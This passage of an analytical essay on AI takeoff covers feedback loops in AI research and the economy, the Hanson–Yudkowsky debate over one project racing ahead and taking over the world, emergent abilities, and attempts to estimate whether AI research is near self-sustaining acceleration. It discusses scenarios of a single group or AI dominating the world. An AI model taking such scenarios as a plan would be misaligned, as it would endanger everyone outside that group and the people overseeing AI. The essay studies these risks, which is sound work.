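- if AI did all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, output in the model would become infinite within six years.

As the share of automated tasks rises from 8 to 13 per cent, growth resembles the neutron population of a subcritical pile, which rises steeply as k nears 1. If the gain rose in proportion to that share, growth would double at 6.5 per cent under the pile's formula. In the economic model it doubles later, at 8 per cent, so it has to rise even more sharply on the way to 13 per cent.

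Thirteen per cent is surprisingly low, since American businesses automated a great deal of work after 1950 without an explosion. The figure is low mainly because Davidson and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, which rules out the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. Workers' share of income then falls in step with the share of tasks they do. If they receive 60 per cent of income today, they would receive about 52 per cent at the threshold. In the past, spending shifted towards the tasks people still had to do, so workers' share of income fell much less than their share of tasks. A large fall in workers' share of income would therefore be better evidence for the model than a count of tasks that AI can perform.

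Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. They show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the dispute becomes one about how fast automation proceeds. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks, so it is better read as the speed of the loops without obstruction than as a forecast.

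### When income buys chips

Cunningham and colleagues extend their own condition in a similar way, and their version applies to one company as well as a national economy. A more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. Some of the chips and data go into training, which improves the AI directly. Other chips run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. The extended condition is that the feedback gain from the software loop, G, plus the gains from these two routes must exceed 1.

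Suppose that G is 0.6 and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises income by 0.3 per cent. If a 1 per cent increase in both training compute and data raises capability by 1 per cent, the training route adds 0.3. If the research route adds another 0.15, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates. If income rose by only 0.2 per cent, the two routes would add 0.2 and 0.1, and the total would be 0.9, which is below the threshold. The company's algorithms are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from its sales.

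The training route could exceed 1 by itself. Progress would then accelerate without any help from AI in research, because better AI would bring in enough revenue to pay for still larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies already reinvest income from AI this way, which shows that the loop exists but not that it exceeds 1.

A calculation for one company can also mislead when applied to the industry. One laboratory can double its order for chips without much effect on their price. If every laboratory does so at once, they mostly bid up the price until chip makers expand production. The feedback loop then depends on how fast companies can design chips and build factories, not only on how much laboratories spend.

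### Three loops at three speeds

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips). In the chip-production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. The table gives Forethought's very rough estimates, which ignore regulation and conflict. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

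| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the faster loops | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 65% | 75% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 100,000-fold |

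The slower loops are more likely to exceed 1. The return to hardware research has been about 5, so it could fall a lot and still be high enough for that loop to exceed 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which puts the loop at 1 if materials stay available. Any improvement in the robots pushes it higher.

The percentages are judgements, and they are not independent. If the software and chip-technology loops had independent chances of 50 and 65 per cent of being strong enough alone, the chance that at least one would be is over 82 per cent. Forethought puts it at 75 per cent, which makes sense if the same mistake, such as underestimating bottlenecks, would affect both estimates.

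A slow feedback loop can push a system past the threshold for self-sustaining growth without making that growth fast. Suppose each improvement to AI leads to further improvement 0.7 times as large through software after six months, and 0.4 times as large through chips after three years. The total is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1. If research itself takes little time compared with these delays, a small lead doubles about every ten years. If both delays were six months, it would double every 3.6 years. With the original delays, raising the software figure to 1.1 and leaving the chip figure at 0.4 would cut the doubling time to about 20 months. While the software figure is below 1, growth depends on the slower feedback through chips, much as growth in the Chicago pile depended on delayed neutrons.

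80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly expects that loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for a software explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, however, that the fastest loops involve only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower parts also advanced.

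Forethought describes three ways the loops could combine. In the gradual case, neither software nor chip technology is enough for an explosion, which has to wait for factories and begins at roughly the pace of progress in the early 2020s. In the bumpy case, software very quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops take over later. In the rapid case, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before the software gains run out.

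Which loop passes the threshold also affects who controls the outcome. A software explosion needs only existing chips, so it would probably happen in the United States, perhaps within one company. An explosion that depended on chip technology would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some influence. If it needed new factories, mines and power plants, Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a large part. So a government outside the United States has a practical reason to care whether the software gain is 0.9 or 1.1, even if it is sure that the gain for the world economy as a whole is above 1.

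### Laboratories that learn from one another

In Burtsev's model of competing laboratories, the whole field can be supercritical even when every laboratory's own reproduction number is below 1, the same result that Davidson and colleagues reach for sectors. The model uses a matrix with each laboratory's own reproduction number on the diagonal, and the other entries measure how strongly one laboratory's improvements help another. The field is supercritical when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1.

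Many weak links between laboratories can raise the total reproduction number above 1, just as one strong link can. If five laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each gains 0.1 from every other, the total is 0.7 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.1. With four laboratories, it is exactly 1. But adding laboratories won't raise the total indefinitely, because they often discover the same things, and a laboratory gains nothing from a rival's idea that it already has.

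Burtsev compares three imaginary fields. In the closed field, laboratories share little and the leader starts at exactly 1. In the open field, all the laboratories are below 1 but share a great deal. In the third, blocs of countries compete, work harder and exchange ideas slowly. The table lists the levels he uses for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

| Field | Research effort | Delay | Years to the lower level | Years from there to the higher level |
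|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The open field has the least effort and still makes the final step fastest. This illustrates how exchange can matter more than effort, but it is not evidence that openness would have that effect, because Burtsev chose all the values and the three fields differ in effort, delay and exchange at once. Openness also has no drawbacks in his model. If laboratories had to publish everything, they might earn less and invest less, and the own gains on the diagonal would fall as the cross gains rose.

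The result complicates a common proposal for making AI safer, which is a rule to keep improvements secret. Such a rule might slow the field as a whole by reducing what its members gain from one another's work. But it would also help the leading laboratory stay ahead, since its competitors could no longer copy it. A government would have to decide whether it feared the field's speed more than one company's dominance.

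### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

Hanson's main objection to "foom" concerns where to draw the boundary of the system. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists tend to greatly underestimate how much the machines and groups they imagine would depend on everyone else. People became rich through a worldwide division of labour, in which each place relies on advances made elsewhere. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but a richer world can afford to spend more on it.

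Hanson used the name "local singularity" for a scenario in which one small group improves its technology so fast that it takes over the world. This would require an area of technology where progress depends only on advances within that area. A few researchers would have to be able to keep making those advances, and the advances would have to be enough to overpower everyone else. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen a technology like this.

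Hanson returned to the point in the 2008 debate, using an imaginary company called UberTool. In his and Yudkowsky's collected posts, he describes tools that help improve other tools, so that A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. UberTool plans to run such a cycle in secret until it can dominate most industries. Hanson argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also thought that information had come to leak much more easily over time. The first form of life left no trace of any rivals, but the first societies to take up farming or industry gained a much smaller advantage because others could copy them.

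Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 post *Total Nano Domination* that sufficiently advanced technology would remove a group's dependence on the outside economy. He wrote that a group with molecular manufacturing could make much of its own supply chain and might not need outside energy or raw materials. A reader asked why such a group would refuse outside resources, and suggested that the greater danger was a company like Google, which takes from the rest of the world and does not share everything it builds.

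The reader's version is more plausible because it requires secrecy but not self-sufficiency. But a one-way flow doesn't raise the eigenvalue, as the example with two piles showed. Ideas that a secretive laboratory takes from others act like a neutron source. They speed up the laboratory and put it ahead, but its progress would slow if the supply stopped. To leave the rest of the world behind permanently, the laboratory would need a gain above 1 on its own.

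In 2013, Yudkowsky gave a reason to think one project might manage this. Few people are scientists, few scientists work on the problems that matter most for AI, and many duplicate one another's work. They exchange ideas slowly through speech, and their neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Given these losses, he suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to the relevant problems. An AI ahead of its competitors could also use most of its computing power for research, without having to earn money.

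He also argued from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, he said, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none dominates by having the best poison. Yet humans dominate. Hanson's point about leaks exposes a flaw in this comparison. Chimpanzees could not copy human genes, but a laboratory's competitors can hire its staff and study its products. Human dominance is therefore better evidence about laboratories that can keep their secrets than about those that can't.

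Both positions fit into one matrix. If the software loop inside a laboratory exceeds 1, growth can be local, as Yudkowsky expects. If only the combination of laboratories, chip makers and customers exceeds 1, growth accelerates across the economy, as Hanson expects. All laboratories then speed up together, and each would slow down if cut off from the others. Today's AI developers depend on chips from several countries, which favours Hanson's view of how the field works now. This dependence is weak evidence about whether a software explosion could happen on chips that a laboratory already owns.

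### People, ideas and more people

The world economy once had a feedback loop of this kind, in which a larger population had more ideas and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes how economists have used this loop to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years.

In his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer tested the idea that larger populations grow faster because they produce more ideas. If each person has the same chance of having a useful idea and population always grows to match the food supply, then the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, so each doubling should take half as long as the one before. Kremer found that this pattern fitted population estimates for most of history, from a million years ago until the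 mid-twentieth century.

He also compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another by the end of the last Ice Age: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If ideas spread only within each region, the regions with more people should have advanced faster. The order in about 1500, when Europeans were restoring contact, broadly matched this prediction. Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This supports Hanson's view that isolation slows technological progress, although five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

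A quantity that grows this way becomes infinite at a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to estimates of world population and announced, partly in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A simplified version of their formula calculates the population by dividing 200 billion by the number of years left until 2027.

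| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 40 | 8.0 |

The formula stayed accurate for another thirty years and then failed completely. As people became richer, they chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people, even though food and ideas were not in short supply. The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The matrix entry for the effect of output on population had dropped close to zero, which was enough to break the loop even though the other entries stayed strong.

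*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, fitted world output since 10,000 BC to a model that allows for random shocks. The median projected date at which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman, who didn't expect infinite output, took the result as a sign that the historical process is unstable and that something outside the model must eventually change. Falling birth rates are one such change, and a projection from the whole of history gives them little weight.

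### How good are the early data?

These curves rely on numbers that nobody recorded. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to ten million. If there were 200 million people in AD 1, the population grew by an average of 0.05 per cent a year on the lower estimate and 0.03 per cent on the higher one. That error is large enough to make growth before and after farming look more or less alike. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane makes this criticism in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*.

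Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied the same criticism to takeoff in his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the early data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a single transition with its own causes. Hanson's estimates also suggest steps, with the world economy doubling about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years between the start of farming and industrialization, and every fifteen years since. Within each period, the economy could have grown exponentially at a steady rate.

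If growth followed a smooth curve because a single loop stayed above 1 until births fell, restoring the loop with AI should restore the acceleration. If growth came in steps, another step is possible, but there are only two past examples from which to judge its timing and size. The link between population and ideas is plausible under either reading, and Kremer's comparison of separated regions gives it some support that doesn't depend on the shape of the world curve.

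### Tests for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of acceleration in modern data instead. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (final version 2021) considers an economy in which computers and software become ever cheaper. If they are good substitutes for other inputs, growth should eventually take off. Before it does, productivity growth should rise, capital's share of income should grow, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital.

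Most of these signs were missing from the American data. Capital's share of income had risen slowly, and productivity growth had not risen. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The data are good evidence that the economy-wide loop had not passed its threshold when he wrote, but weaker evidence about later years. AI did little research in the period he studied, and a software loop inside a few companies could become strong before it affected national productivity figures.

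### For and against explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), considers whether AI could restore the link from output to labour that broke in the old loop. More investment increases the stock of AI workers, though not the supply of human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu first argue that standard growth models generally produce explosive growth once people can turn output into more labour. Doubling the number of workers and machines can double output with existing technology, and the extra workers also find new ideas, so output more than doubles.

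This loop can accelerate even when the return to research is far below 1. If land, minerals and other fixed inputs account for 10 per cent of production, doubling everything else produces 0.9 doublings of output. If the return to research for the whole economy is 0.3, close to the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, better technology eventually adds another 0.3, for a total of 1.2. The total stays above 1 as long as the share of fixed inputs is smaller than the return to research. If fixed inputs accounted for 40 per cent, the total would be 0.9. A return of 0.3 would rule out acceleration in a loop that improved only software, but here most of the gain comes from using the AI workforce's output to expand that workforce.

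Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, because companies can build computers faster than people can raise children. They add that if AI automated many tasks within a short period, output could jump even without a lasting feedback loop. Such a jump would look explosive for some years, even though no threshold was involved.

In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh the case for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation. They think most of these objections are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. They name regulation, physical bottlenecks, the value of superhuman abilities, and the pace of automation as the main open questions.

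Explosive growth here usually means about 30 per cent a year, a rate that would double the world economy in less than three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this review and Open Philanthropy's earlier report useful thought experiments with limited methods. The criticism is fair to the extent that a growth model assumes AI can replace workers across the economy, which is the point in dispute. The models can still show what would follow if it could, and where the feedback loop might break. The last such loop broke when richer families had fewer children, which the curves fitted to population had given no reason to expect.

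## Phase transitions and sudden gains in capability

AI progress could also be sudden without feedback, if a slightly larger model or a little more training produced an ability that earlier models lacked. Writers who expect this often compare it to the freezing of water, which stays liquid as it cools from 5 °C to 1 °C and then turns to ice when it cools a few more degrees.

### What physics requires of a phase transition

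When water freezes, its molecules stay the same but their arrangement changes. Physicists describe such a change with a control parameter, such as temperature, and an order parameter, which measures how far the new arrangement has formed. They also need to know how the change depends on the system's size, because only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp transition. In a finite system, the change is spread over a range of temperatures that narrows as the system grows. If the change stays gradual however large the system gets, physicists call it a smooth crossover. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a steep curve at a single size could be either a phase transition or a smooth crossover.

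Freezing is abrupt with respect to temperature, not time. A lake can take weeks to freeze, partly because water gives off heat as it turns to ice. Similarly, an ability might jump when training compute doubles, but if compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling takes six months.

A jump in ability and a feedback gain, G, above 1 can also occur separately. Suppose a new model scores 80 per cent on a chemistry test where the previous one scored 5 per cent. If neither model helps with AI research, G is zero before and after the jump. Conversely, G could be 1.2 while every skill improves smoothly.

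The two claims are connected if the new ability is useful for AI research. One such jump might raise G, the gain in AI research, from 0.8 to 1.3 within a single generation of models. That would give a reason to expect G to pass 1 quickly, which Yudkowsky's example of the almost critical pile lacked.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but the human brain is three or four times as large. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that our ancestors' brains improved in small steps and never gained a special module for engineering, yet only humans have reached the Moon. They infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that AI probably has one too. Perhaps several abilities must all be good enough before they work well together. AI might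 lack only long-term memory or continuous learning, and its capability might jump once developers fixed that. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a feedback loop as a separate possible cause of a jump.

Their figures also show that size is a poor guide to where a threshold lies. Language models grew roughly a thousandfold in the four years to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate is right. That equals five or six successive increases as large as the one in brain size from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI has had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so the thresholds that mattered for humans may not apply to it.

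Christiano replied in his 2018 essay that evolution was not selecting for technology, science or culture. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on these, so evolution could go a very long time without making simple changes that would greatly improve them. Shared knowledge also benefits whole groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals. He argued that evolution makes smooth progress on the traits it selects for, and that other traits can change abruptly. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected it to rise more smoothly.

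Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examines this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Christiano's argument also requires that people keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to AI, which Ngo considers only 30 per cent likely. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent. Ngo points out that researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Training also determines most of a modern network's details, so its developers could easily overlook an important improvement. Even so, Ngo ends up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

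Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that small changes to a chimpanzee-like design produced much wider abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. This shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will find one before they find many improvements with smaller effects.

The human jump may also have had more to do with culture than with individual brains. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as people copy skills more accurately. If each person teaches one other, and the learner copies the skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) people. That is 10 people when p is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. The same formula describes a subcritical pile, with k in place of p. On this account, human history is an example of feedback near a threshold, and the amount of knowledge people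 could accumulate changed suddenly.

Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Before culture, what each animal learned was lost when it died. Progress jumped once people could build on what earlier generations had learned. Pope argues that developers do not train AI in such a wasteful way, so AI will not get a similar jump. The human case is good evidence that small changes can have enormous effects, but weak evidence that the next increase in model size will have such an effect.

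### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Evidence from AI seemed to support sudden jumps in capability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, connects their definition to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different", on how a change in quantity can become a change in kind.

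In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of these jumps to how researchers had scored the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that a score can rise suddenly if it depends on a smoothly improving quantity raised to a high power. For example, if a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and errors are independent and equally likely at each step, its chance of success is its per-step accuracy raised to the 50th power.

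| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 13% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows would think the model had suddenly learned the task. But accuracy on each step rose by only a tenth, and anyone who had measured it could have predicted the result. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument removes much of the mystery about such jumps, but the effects are still sudden for anyone who needs the whole task done.

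Continuous scores can mislead as well. The Brier score, for example, measures the squared error in a model's stated probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither has learned anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses an example of this kind to dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence.

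Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table among them. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves counted about 8 per cent of the tests with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, as still emergent.

### Abrupt changes during training

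More recent studies have found that some changes during training are abrupt. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

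The chance of success rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose successful models score 90 per cent and the others score zero. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the average score rises from 36 to 54, but the most common result jumps from zero to 90. A laboratory that trains one large model at a time sees only one result, so it could easily mistake luck for a threshold. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change with size, which was that successful models first appeared at a minimum size, when most models of that size still failed to learn the skill.

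Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced some of these jumps to changes in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to choose which earlier words to draw on. In models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, abilities such as repeating a sequence appeared suddenly when the model learned the right attention pattern. The timing varied at random, although larger models made the jump earlier on average. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability at once.

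The clearest test against the physicists' standard concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Bi and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and used the number of hours on the clock as the size of the system. Their control parameter was the share of possible sums used in training. As the number of hours increased, the change became sharper and stayed centred on a share of roughly 40 per cent. Their statistical tests strongly favoured a transition over a simple model of a smooth crossover, but did not establish which type of transition it was.

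This is good evidence that learning can have a phase transition in something close to the physical sense. The evidence doesn't carry over directly to ever larger language models. Bi and colleagues kept the network the same throughout because they consider networks with different numbers of parameters to be different kinds of system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a sharp change in performance can come from many parts that each improve gradually. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

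### Predicting a jump

A sudden jump in capability would be less dangerous if people could foresee it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed attempts to predict large models' test scores from those of small models, and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models which predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to know in advance.

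Some narrower forecasts work better. Barez and colleagues describe a method that trains small models further on a task and predicts whether the ability to do it will appear in models with up to four times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the method gives about a year's warning.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when a capability would suddenly appear within individual training runs. The capability was induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting C after "A B C A B". Induction depends on a component that looks back at the previous word, and Howe's rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after that component formed. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on 20 new models in two unfamiliar settings, and it was right for 19 of them. Watching the model's overall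 error typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

When Howe made the component useful for something else, the rule failed, giving false alarms on all ten models that could not learn induction. Adding an early sign of the behaviour itself to the rule removed them. Like Fermi, Howe could make a forecast because researchers already knew the mechanism and what to measure. For most abilities that would matter in a takeoff, nobody has an equivalent of the neutron counter. Barez and colleagues write that nearly all other evidence for early warnings comes from analysis done after training had finished.

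### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how hard it is to infer the cause of a jump from scores alone. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

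Steady improvement could produce these scores, even though they look like a phase transition. The last column below shows the accuracy per step that would produce each score if every game were a chain of 50 equally hard steps. The real games are more varied, so the column is only an illustration.

| Date in 2026 | Best score | Accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| March | Under 1% | Under 91.2% |
| Before 24 July | 7.8% | 95.0% |
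| 24 July | 30.2% | 97.6% |
| November | 79% | 99.5% |

Better reasoning probably accounts for part of the rise. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning and notes that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. But scores also depend on how people run a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the earlier record, and OpenAI later said that the same model could beat Opus 5 with its latest programming interface and two extra settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they were available to all users. If Sol's two results are comparable, its score rose roughly fourfold without new training.

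Feedback could also have contributed, if AI helped develop the later models, but the scores would look the same whether AI had done most of that research or none of it. Records of how models play are more informative. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. Repeating this for later models could show which mistakes had disappeared. Finding out whether research by AI had contributed would also require the laboratories' internal records of who or what made the improvements.

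## Measuring how close AI research is to the threshold

Fermi's team worked out the critical point of Chicago Pile-1 while the pile was still too small to sustain a reaction. In a subcritical pile whose source supplies S neutrons per generation, the neutron population N settles at S/(1 − k). Rearranging this gives S/N = 1 − k, so 1/N reaches zero when k reaches 1.

The next table uses an imaginary pile in which every layer adds 0.02 to k and the source supplies 100 neutrons per generation.

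| Layers | k | Neutron count | 100 ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.60 | 250 | 0.40 |
| 46 | 0.80 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 51 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 54 | 0.96 | 2,500 | 0.04 |

The counts climb more and more steeply, with no obvious sign of where the threshold is. The last column falls by 0.02 per layer, so an engineer with only the first two rows could predict that it would reach zero at the 56th layer.

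In the real pile, the uranium was also the neutron source, so a bigger pile would have had a higher neutron count even if the chain reaction had grown no stronger. To correct for this, Fermi calculated how much of the rise came from size alone and plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count. Extrapolating the line gave a critical size of about 56 layers. Herbert Anderson's crew laid the 57th layer on the night of 1 December and confirmed by measurement that the pile would now go critical without its cadmium. They left the cadmium in until Fermi and the others could be there.

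A similar formula applies to AI research. Feedback multiplies steady growth by 1/(1 − G), so 1 − G is the growth rate without feedback divided by the rate with it. Both rates are hard to measure. Fermi's team added one layer at a time and could wait for the neutron count to settle after each, but AI laboratories change their models, staff and chips at the same time. Growth may also take years to settle, and nobody knows how fast algorithms would have improved without help from AI.

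### Fifteen per cent per point

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate G from its parts instead. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

Across many models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.718, so a one-point gain takes roughly 15 per cent more compute (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Cunningham and colleagues assume that improving algorithms by a given percentage raises the index as much as increasing compute by the same percentage, so a one-point gain also takes about 15 per cent better algorithms. With their value of 1 for r, the return to research, that improvement takes 15 per cent more research effort. A one-point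 gain is therefore enough to produce the next one if it raises research effort by 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain, so they took the whole increase to have happened over the 16 points. That is about 9 per cent per point, and it gives:

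G = 1 × (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

At that strength, feedback would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, but progress would still depend on outside inputs. Every number in the calculation is uncertain, and the last column of the table shows how changing one of them affects G.

| Input | Value used | Main weakness | G with another value |
|---|---|---|---|
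| Return to research | 1 | Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely | 1.18 if efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold |
| Index points per unit of algorithmic progress | 6.5 | Some algorithms help mainly in large models, and data on training compute since 2024 are scarce | 0.28 if better algorithms help half as much as compute |
| Staff productivity | 4 times | Staff estimated it themselves | 0.28 if the true figure is 2 times |
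| Share of research effort that AI speeds up | All of it | Research also needs compute | 0.19 if labour is a third of the effort |

Most of these changes lower G, but the one that raises it is enough to push it above 1. The data are also mismatched, because the staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

The survey is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Redwood Research would prefer an outside group to question employees who understand in detail how the company's research works.

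Experiments don't rely on self-reports, but they can err in the other direction. In an update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. A trial that leaves out such tasks will understate the benefit of AI.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the same quantity from spending. An older study implies that one more index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. If laboratories spend efficiently, 1 per cent more AI researchers raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by AI's share of research spending. Even at the 30 per cent figure, laboratories would then have to spend at least half their research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold.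 No laboratory publishes that share. If it were 10 per cent, G would be between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the survey estimate of 0.56. The two methods give different enough results that 0.56 is best treated as an illustration of how to do the calculation.

The estimate of 0.56 is also an average over more than a year of rapid change. If AI made staff 1.4 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after the other six, G would be about 0.2 over the first stretch and 1.1 over the second, but the average would still be 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI research has not been accelerating by itself but could begin to do so soon.

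### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

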